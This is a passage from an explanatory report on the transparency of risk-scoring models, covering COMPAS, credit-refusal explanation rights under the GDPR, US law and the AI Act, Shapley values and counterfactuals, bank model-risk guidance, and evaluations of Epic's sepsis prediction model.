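Both studies used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for *Machine Bias*, its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. Its reporters obtained Broward County defendants' scores through public records requests, then matched them with jail and prison records. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

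Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. The company applied a different test, checking whether people with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race, and found that they were.

Both sides can be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A are later arrested, and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and in both groups 60% of those flagged are later arrested. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who are not arrested, or 40%, but only 8 of the 80 in B, or 10%. When arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalise both the share of flagged people who are later arrested and the share of people wrongly flagged among those who are not. A court that knew the formula would still have to decide which measure it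 should care about.

Because ProPublica published its data, other people could find mistakes in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the reporters applied a two-year cut-off to people who were not rearrested but not to those who were. Correcting this lowers the rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, while the false alarm rates and overall accuracy hardly change. In the corrected data, predicting that no one would be rearrested would be right 64% of the time, almost as often as COMPAS. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a risk score, since a prediction that is the same for every defendant can't separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

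ProPublica also claimed that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) challenged this claim about how the formula worked. ProPublica had to assume how the score depended on age. If that assumption was wrong, its regression could attribute an effect of age to race, because age and race are correlated in the data.

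Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the age curve themselves. For each age, they looked for people with no criminal history whose current arrest was their first. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, since nothing else in the formula adds to it. The lowest scores lay on a curve, although the equation in COMPAS's guide for practitioners would give a straight line, because each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. An earlier version of the paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), estimates that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score for general crime by 0.56, while ageing from 55 to 65 lowers it by 0.21.

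After subtracting this curve, the researchers found no clear sign that COMPAS depended on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history. They could not prove that it didn't, because their data had no answers to the 22 questions on work, education and substance abuse, and they had to assume that some people at each age had given the least risky answers. They also found people with long criminal histories and low scores but could not tell whether staff had made mistakes or the formula had worked as intended.

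Northpointe replied that the equation in the guide was only an "informal" description and that the guide did not cover how the program transformed its variables. Rudin and colleagues answered that practitioners and reporters could easily make the same mistake, since the guide prints an equation. Northpointe also told them that the program counts arrests, whereas they had used charges. When they switched to arrests, the influence of criminal history became somewhat clearer. The company described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs, which would make it a black box because of secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin and colleagues report that the company was trying to publish the model under a patent.

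### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Companies say they would stop investing in new tools if competitors could copy them. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should not let suppliers withhold evidence for this reason. Judges in civil cases often order a company to show its secrets to the other side under a protective order, which forbids using them outside the case, and she sees no reason to give criminal defendants less access.

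The market for DNA software offers some support. The maker of TrueAllele has told courts that revealing its code would ruin the company. The maker of its main rival, STRmix, lets defence experts see the code under a protective order and claimed 54% of the American market in 2017. Access can also reveal faults. New York City's medical examiner had kept the code of its own DNA program secret for years. When a federal judge ordered the city to show it to one defendant, his experts soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

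A protective order would have helped Loomis more than it would help someone assessed by a large neural network, because a statistician could read a logistic regression in an afternoon and tell the court how much each arrest had counted toward the score. Such an order would do less for prisoners such as Rodríguez, who had no expert and relied on comparing results with other inmates.

### Objections to interpretable risk scores

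Good interpretable models take work, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. CORELS is free, but somebody still has to clean the criminal records, choose the age bands and decide whether to count arrests or convictions. A county without such staff may find it easier to buy a finished product. Rudin replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model does, and academics have already built public models for rearrest. The county would still need someone to test a public model on local records, but it ought to do that with COMPAS as well.

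Some philosophers think people can trust a model without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can show that an opaque method is reliable if other methods independently check its results. A court could likewise learn from past cases how often a score is right. But that record would not have told Rodríguez whether his own score was wrong, and a parole board never finds out what a prisoner it denied parole would have done if released.

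The most serious objection is that people can understand a rule and still find it unjust. ProPublica reported in April 2025 on a Louisiana law that lets a risk score called TIGER prevent thousands of prisoners from getting parole. The score uses factors that prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation, so a prisoner who knew every weight still could not improve the result. People can argue against a published rule, but a court or legislature has to be willing to change it.

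### The law and the use of COMPAS today

According to Written Description (2017), a patent law blog, the US Supreme Court asked the government's lawyers for their views on Loomis's case and then declined to hear it. The Court has therefore never ruled on whether judges may use secret risk scores in sentencing, and the Wisconsin decision binds only that state's courts.

Legislatures can go further, as Idaho did in a 2019 law on pretrial risk scores. The law requires builders to open the records behind the scores to public inspection and prevents them from using trade secrecy to withhold information from a party to a criminal case.

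New York's parole board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in an article summarised by Fordham Law News (2023). The score can also help a prisoner, because state rules require the board to give reasons if it denies parole against a favourable score. In one *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021), the board's appeals unit overturned a denial after the prisoner complained that the board had ignored or departed from his COMPAS results. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, found that commissioners also turned down people with low scores. In 90% of the interviews they sampled, the board based its refusal at least partly on the original crime.

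## Reasons given for refused credit

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Unlike the American defendants who wanted to know how COMPAS worked, she could rely on a statute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions about them.

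### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give the customer, whom the courts call CK, this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from these how the company had arrived at her score.

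CK won the case, but the company sent her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already complied. When CK sued again, Vienna's Administrative Court found signs that the company's account was untrue. The company had shown her a score indicating very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

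The judges held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. This right is mainly meant to let her give her side and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A company therefore cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

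An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have much more, including the data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With this information, a statistician could recalculate CK's score and check whether the company had told the truth. A short explanation is easier for CK to follow, but she cannot tell from it whether it is true.

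The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK can use her separate right of access to see the credit profile behind the refusal and check the data in it. The company must also explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot withhold information from everyone because it considers it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. CK may still never see the formula, but someone independent of the company will. Wisconsin's judges, by contrast, ruled on Eric Loomis's case without knowing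 how COMPAS weighed its factors.

The right covers only decisions that a computer makes on its own. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for credit agencies to use this limit to avoid the right. It ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The 2025 judgment did not settle CK's dispute, which the Austrian court must decide on the basis of the ruling, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

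### Shapley values

A company that scores applicants with a short points table can explain a refusal by showing the applicant where she lost points, but one that uses a black box needs a post-hoc method to work out the reasons. Many such methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, such as that of a typical successful applicant.

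The calculation starts with the reference applicant and replaces her inputs with the refused applicant's, one at a time. Each time, it records how much the score changes. The size of a change can depend on what has already been replaced, so the method goes through every possible order and averages the results. In symbols, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

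Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already replaced, and v(S) is the score after replacing them. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a lender gives applicants a score of 10 if they have lived at the same address for two years and missed no payments in the past year, and 0 otherwise. Anna moved six months ago and missed a payment in the past year, so she meets neither condition, while the reference applicant meets both.

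| Order of replacement | Change due to address | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Address first | 10 to 0, so −10 | 0 to 0, so 0 |
| Missed payment first | 0 to 0, so 0 | 10 to 0, so −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −5 |

The two values add up to −10, the whole difference between Anna's score and the reference applicant's. Much of the method's appeal is that it leaves no part of the score unexplained. The equal split also seems fair, because the two conditions play the same role in the rule.

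But Anna's score would still be 0 if she only stayed at her address for another year and a half, or only cleared up the missed payment. She could easily misread the 5 points attributed to her address as the number she would gain by staying. The Shapley values describe the lender's rule correctly, but they are a poor guide to how she could raise her score.

The two values also depend on the reference, meaning whom Anna is compared with. Somebody who meets only the address condition also scores 0, so compared with that person Anna has no shortfall to divide and both values are 0. If the reference is instead the average of all applicants, a quarter of whom meet both conditions, the average score is 2.5 and each condition gets −1.25. These results are all correct, because each explains Anna's score by a different comparison.

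Anyone can do the calculation by hand with two inputs, but with 20 there are more than a million combinations to try. For large models, software such as SHAP, which some of the data scientists used to examine a model of incomes, therefore takes shortcuts or estimates the values from a sample.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have given the applicant a different result, usually the smallest such change. Anna's is that she would have scored 10 if she had lived at her address for two years and missed no payments. Unlike the Shapley values, this shows her that she needs both.

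The Court of Justice suggested something similar, that CK be told how different data would have changed her result. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, had to find his own counterfactual by comparing himself with other inmates.

Somebody has to decide how to measure changes before finding the smallest one. The lender cannot use a formula to determine whether staying at an address for another 18 months is a smaller change for Anna than paying off a debt, because one takes patience and the other takes money. The lender or its software supplier also has to decide whether to consider changes that an applicant cannot make, such as being ten years older.

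That decision depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know which factors she can change, while one who wants to contest the refusal may need to know about factors she can't. If CK would have got her contract had she been a man or lived in another street, that fact would be useless as advice but would probably be her best argument in court.

Counterfactuals also go out of date. If Anna pays every bill for 18 months, the lender may have retrained its model by then and may refuse her for another reason. A company that gives such an explanation is describing the model it used on the day of the refusal, and it need not promise anything about later models.

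### How a lender can choose among true reasons

Suppose the lender adds an exception to its rule, so that anyone who owns a home also scores 10. Anna rents. The reference applicant owns a home and meets the other two conditions. The calculation can replace the reference applicant's three inputs with Anna's in six orders. In four of them, the score drops when home ownership is replaced. In one it drops at the address, and in one at the missed payment. The Shapley values are therefore −6.7 for not owning a home and −1.7 for each of the others.

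The lender now has several explanations to choose from:

| Method | What the lender would tell Anna |
|---|---|
| Largest Shapley value | The main reason was that she does not own a home |
| Counterfactual with the fewest changes | She would have got the loan if she owned a home |
| Counterfactual limited to what she can change soon | She would have got the loan with two years at her address and no missed payments |

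All three explanations are true. But suppose the record of Anna's missed payment is wrong. Only the last explanation mentions the payment, so only that one would lead her to look for the mistake. A lender that wants to avoid disputes can tell her that she doesn't own a home, which she cannot deny or quickly change.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider this kind of conflict, in which the party explaining a decision does not want it overturned. They argue that there is no single correct explanation of what a complex model did, even considering only the information the model had. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the customer nor an examiner can contest. The explanation methods leave enough choices open that it can have both without designing its explanations to defeat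 any particular test. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately mislead an examiner with its explanations.

They also point out that a model has only coarse and incomplete information about the world, which limits the reasons an explanation can include. Anna may have moved because she found a better job, which would make her more likely to repay. If the lender records only how long she has lived at her address, no explanation of the model will include the job. She would have to bring it up herself and find somebody at the lender with the authority to consider it.

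Lenders could choose which reasons to give in order to avoid complaints, but this argument doesn't establish how often they do. A lender that wants Anna's business later also has a motive to give her useful advice. A regulator could take the choice away from lenders by prescribing one method and one reference group for everybody, but that would not make the prescribed explanation the most useful one for Anna.

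An interpretable model would help more here, which supports Rudin's case for using such models in high-stakes decisions. The lender's whole rule is two lines long, and if the lender published it, Anna could work out every explanation in the table herself. This works less well for a scorecard with 50 inputs, because somebody still has to choose the few inputs that go into a letter.

It is also uncertain whether explanations help people overturn wrong refusals. The experiments with apartment prices and chest X-rays tested people who were deciding whether to follow a model's output. A refused applicant already disagrees with the output and has to persuade someone else. The kind of explanation that did little for the physicians might therefore still help her if it names a fact she can disprove.

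### Refusal letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must send a letter, called an adverse-action notice, that states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. These duties apply whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so they cover more cases than CK's right under the GDPR.

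The letters can still be very brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that two years would have been enough. A letter to Anna under the original rule could list "length of residence" and "recent missed payments". Both reasons would be accurate, but she would not learn that fixing only one of them would still get her refused.

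The commentary also leaves lenders some choice about which reasons to list. For a points-based system, it accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, or with all applicants. In either case the lender looks for the factors on which the refused person fell furthest below the average. The two comparisons can lead to different letters, as these invented figures show:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
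|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 16 (6 more) | 26 (16 more) |
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 (10 more) | 32 (12 more) |

A lender that compares the applicant with people who barely passed would list missed payments as the first reason for refusal, while one that compares them with everyone who applied would list length of credit history first. Shapley values depend on the choice of reference in the same way, and the problem arises here even though the model is a table of points that any clerk could read.

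A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does more to help applicants find errors. If a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Anna could find the false record of a missed payment this way without understanding the model, whatever reasons the lender gave in its letter.

### When banning complex models is worse than an audit

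The law can also let a regulator choose the question, and a regulator has no interest in making refusals hard to contest. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a regulator who oversees a lender but cannot fully understand its scoring model. The lender chooses the scoring model that suits it best, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as fewer refusals of minority applicants or scores that remain reliable in a recession.

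The regulator sees only a simplified description. In the paper, this is a linear projection, which works like a regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. It finds the weighted sum of those variables that comes closest to the real scores. The regulator cannot see whatever the sum fails to reproduce.

The regulator can respond by banning every model too complex for her to read in full, or by auditing a simplified description of each complex model and rejecting those whose description shows a problem. A ban stops the lender from pursuing its own aims unseen, but both sides lose the accuracy that only a complex model could provide. An audit preserves most of that accuracy, but the lender can still do as it likes in the parts of the model that the description does not cover.

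Blattner and colleagues prove that a ban can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between her ideal and the lender's. If an accurate score needs hundreds of inputs and the two sides disagree only about how to treat applicants from a few postcodes, a ban would sacrifice a lot of accuracy to fix a fault that a description of how the model treats those postcodes would reveal. But if ten inputs predict almost as well as hundreds, and the lender can gain from small distortions scattered throughout the model, an audit would miss most of the distortions and a ban would reduce accuracy only slightly.

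The benefit of an audit depends on which variables the regulator asks about. Many explanation tools look for the variables that best summarise a model's average behaviour. A variable that hardly matters for most people, but lowers the scores of one group, would not appear in that summary. The paper instead recommends targeted descriptions, which focus on the regulator's particular concern. A regulator concerned about minority applicants should ask for the variables that differ most between the groups.

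The researchers tried this on records from a large credit bureau. They trained boosted trees with more than 500 inputs on over 200,000 borrowers, then measured how much more likely the lender would be to approve a non-minority applicant than a minority applicant:

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple regression on a few variables | About 3.5 points |
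| Complex model, general description | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted description | Close to zero |

The simple regression also predicted repayment considerably worse than the complex models. In another test, where the regulator cared about how scores perform in a bad economy, audited complex models again did better than the simple one, in both good and bad economies.

These results are strong evidence against forcing lenders to use very simple formulas, but weaker evidence against interpretable models in general. The researchers compared boosted trees with a linear regression on a few variables. They did not test a readable additive model like the one for pneumonia, which comes much closer to the accuracy of boosted trees on many data sets. If a regulator required such a model, lenders' predictions might be only slightly less accurate.

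A targeted audit also works only for problems the regulator has thought of. An audit for racial differences would not have found a problem like the asthma rule, which the pneumonia researchers noticed because they could read everything their program had learned. Even for a known problem, the regulator needs data that may not exist. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except on mortgage applications, so an auditor usually has to estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses.

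The approach also assumes the simplified description is honest. If the lender chooses the variables or does the calculation itself, the regulator is in much the same position as Anna. A fair approval rate for a group does not mean the lender was right about any particular applicant, so each refused person still needs an explanation.

### Rules for models inside banks

American bank supervisors leave most of the examination to the banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. Model risk here means the financial harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output.

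The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by people with expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. One person may not have all three. The analyst who built a credit model understands it but is not independent, and a junior colleague who finds a fault in it may not have the influence to get it fixed. The agencies also recommend good documentation, partly to keep operations going. This helps a bank when the only person who understands a model leaves.

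The agencies do not require interpretable models. Reviewers should assess whether a model's design makes sense. Where its theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. When a bank buys a model, the supplier may keep the code, data or method secret, but the bank should still learn about the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and keep checking its results.

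Another recommended check is to compare a model's predictions with what happened. In lending, this is possible only for people who got credit. A bank can find out whether a borrower repaid, but not whether someone it refused would have repaid. A review based on outcomes can therefore easily miss the mistakes that people like CK complain about.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. In a footnote, the agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls through its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, repeats the exclusion and announces that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these types. The guidance therefore covers a credit score from boosted trees but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements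 or drafts her refusal letter.

The agencies also exclude rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a manager simply decided to refuse loans to anyone with less than two years at an address, and a programmer coded that rule, the software would probably not count as a model. It could refuse as many people as a neural network, and the duty to give reasons would still apply because it comes from the credit laws.

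The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has revised E-23, its guideline on model risk. The revised version takes effect on 1 May 2027. It defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, and it applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks.

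### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and test accuracy. They must also tell the organisations that deploy the system how to interpret its output, and design it so that people can oversee it. For credit scoring, the supplier assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

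A bank that deploys such a system has duties too. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, tell applicants that the bank is using it, and assess its likely effects on their fundamental rights before first using it.

The Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation. Someone who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that made it. This right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's website.

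This right adds to the GDPR by covering decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. An applicant refused by a loan officer who looked at a score may have no claim to an explanation of an automated decision, but she could use Article 86. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK, whom a computer rejected, would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 is also less specific than the Court of Justice was about what an explanation must contain. An explanation of the "main elements" of a decision might not tell the applicant what she would have needed for a different result.

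People have formally had this right since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text. In practice, nobody can use it yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept Article 86's starting date but postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties for them. Those sections apply from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, which the National Law Review lists among the affected uses.

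According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), no system counts as high-risk until the definition of high-risk applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The Commission gave this explanation in December 2025, when the delay was only a proposal. The law the EU later adopted delays the same definition, so the reasoning still holds.

Some applicants will have to wait longer for a right to an explanation. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it without having to give applicants an explanation under Article 86. Lenders do retrain their models, but it is debatable whether fitting the same design to newer data counts as a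 significant change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their high-risk systems comply.

The European Union also relaxed the original Act's requirement that organisations ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among employees who work with AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support its development. Small firms had found the stricter duty burdensome, and legislators judged that one standard would not suit every organisation. But the lender's staff will have to give the applicant the explanation under Article 86, and they may know little more about a purchased model than the score it produces.

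## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

A hospital, like a bank, can buy a model and know little about it except the scores it produces. The record software that hundreds of American hospitals bought from Epic Systems includes a warning score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Fast treatment improves a patient's chances of survival, but the early symptoms are vague and doctors still miss many cases, as the intensive care physician Tom Valley explains in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

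### A simple formula behind a customer login

Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Epic, describe Epic's original model as a penalised logistic regression in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. "Penalised" means that the procedure for choosing the weights favours small ones, so the model relies less on chance patterns in its training data. Anyone with the list of weights could still calculate a score by hand.

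Epic fitted the weights to records from three health organisations. The inputs include a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. At most hospitals that have published tests, the software updates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

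The model was still a black box to most people, including patients and outside researchers, because Epic showed the details only to customers. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, a spokesperson told critics that customers had "complete transparency". Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and Epic's customer website, UserWeb, had accuracy figures and information on training. Epic's *UserWeb Terms of Use* describe some of the site's content as confidential.

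An administrator who read the model's list of inputs would have found antibiotics on it. A physician might have asked what the score could add once a patient was getting antibiotics, since doctors order them when they already suspect an infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone published a full answer to that question.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the University of Michigan's hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, he became curious about suppliers that disclosed little about their tools. His hospital had a licence for the sepsis model. Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, but nobody had independently validated it.

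Singh and his colleagues published their test in 2021. They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

About 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The score reached Michigan's threshold of 6 in 181 of the 1,000, but only 22 of those patients had sepsis. The model missed the other 44 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of alerts were therefore correct, and staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

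Clinicians gave antibiotics promptly to about 17 of the 22 patients anyway. An alert might therefore have made a difference for five patients in every 1,000 hospitalisations, or one patient for every 38 alerts.

The model caught a third of sepsis cases, but the results were easy to misread. TechTarget reported that it identifies people at risk "just 63 percent of the time", which a manager would take to mean that it caught nearly two-thirds of cases. The figure comes from the model's AUC of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients, not how many cases it finds.

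Epic replied that the model might have saved some of the patients whom clinicians had not treated in time. It also said that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The first point is fair if staff still read the alerts after dozens that made no difference. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because six was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have missed more than 44 patients and would not have changed the AUC of 0.63.

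Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset from when a physician intervened. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated its figures, but objected that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss cases. Under Epic's definition, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as not having it, and an alert for her would count as a false alarm.

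### Scores that followed the doctors

In 2019, Bennett and colleagues found a hint of another problem at five hospitals in Colorado. The Epic model was more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first measured the patient's lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors often order that test because they already suspect sepsis.

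Suppose a patient's score is 3 at eight in the morning. At nine, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders go into the record, and at 9.20 the score rises to 9. At noon, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation of the model would count the 9.20 score as a warning more than two and a half hours in advance, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

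Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took the scores that Epic's software had produced for 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
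|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so staff who picked patients at random would have been right about as often as the alerts in the last row.

The researchers could do this without the model's weights, but they needed to know how doctors work. The records do not show when a doctor began to suspect sepsis. The team, which included physicians and a nurse, chose four orders as signs of suspicion: blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Clinical analysts and engineers checked by hand that the data captured these orders correctly. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the formal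 criteria. A statistician who knew only the criteria would have reported the figure in the second row, 0.62.

The AUC fell to 0.53 when the researchers removed only the scores that came after a blood culture order, but only to 0.61 when they did the same for fluids. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, whereas only 29% of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids.

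Only some of the drop is evidence that the model copied doctors, because any model has less information early in a hospital stay and so faces a harder task. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of Epic's drop may come from the harder task. Leaving out the orders was also not enough to produce a useful early warning.

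### Results from other hospitals

Researchers from Michigan and two other universities tested the original model on more than 800,000 hospital visits at nine hospitals. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUC for each hospital. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the hospital with the lowest rate, 4%, the AUC was 0.72. Very ill patients often have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, which may be why the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

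Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools and calculated an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, with a 95% confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) entirely below Epic's range. This average comes from only three studies, two of which took place at the same Michigan hospital during overlapping periods, so some patients were probably counted twice. The review also omits a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.83. The Colorado team used billing codes too. Differences in how sepsis was defined may therefore explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and those of other researchers.

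### The revised model

Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). In 2022, the company had released a new sepsis model that each hospital can train on its own patients. The new model uses boosted trees, and their complexity also makes it a black box.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new model performed better in all four systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers removed scores that came after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

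The original model did much better in some of these hospitals than it had in the 2021 test. One likely reason is that the new study included people who came to the emergency department and went home, few of whom had sepsis. Low scores for patients whom no doctor was worried about can raise a model's AUC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, the new model's AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department.

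Dutta's team ran the new model silently, without showing the scores to staff. Its results at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms can be set beside those from 2021:

| Per 1,000 hospital visits | Original model, Michigan | New model, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 29 |
| Patients at or above the alert threshold | 181 | 212 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 22 | 24 |
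| Sepsis patients missed | 44 | 5 |

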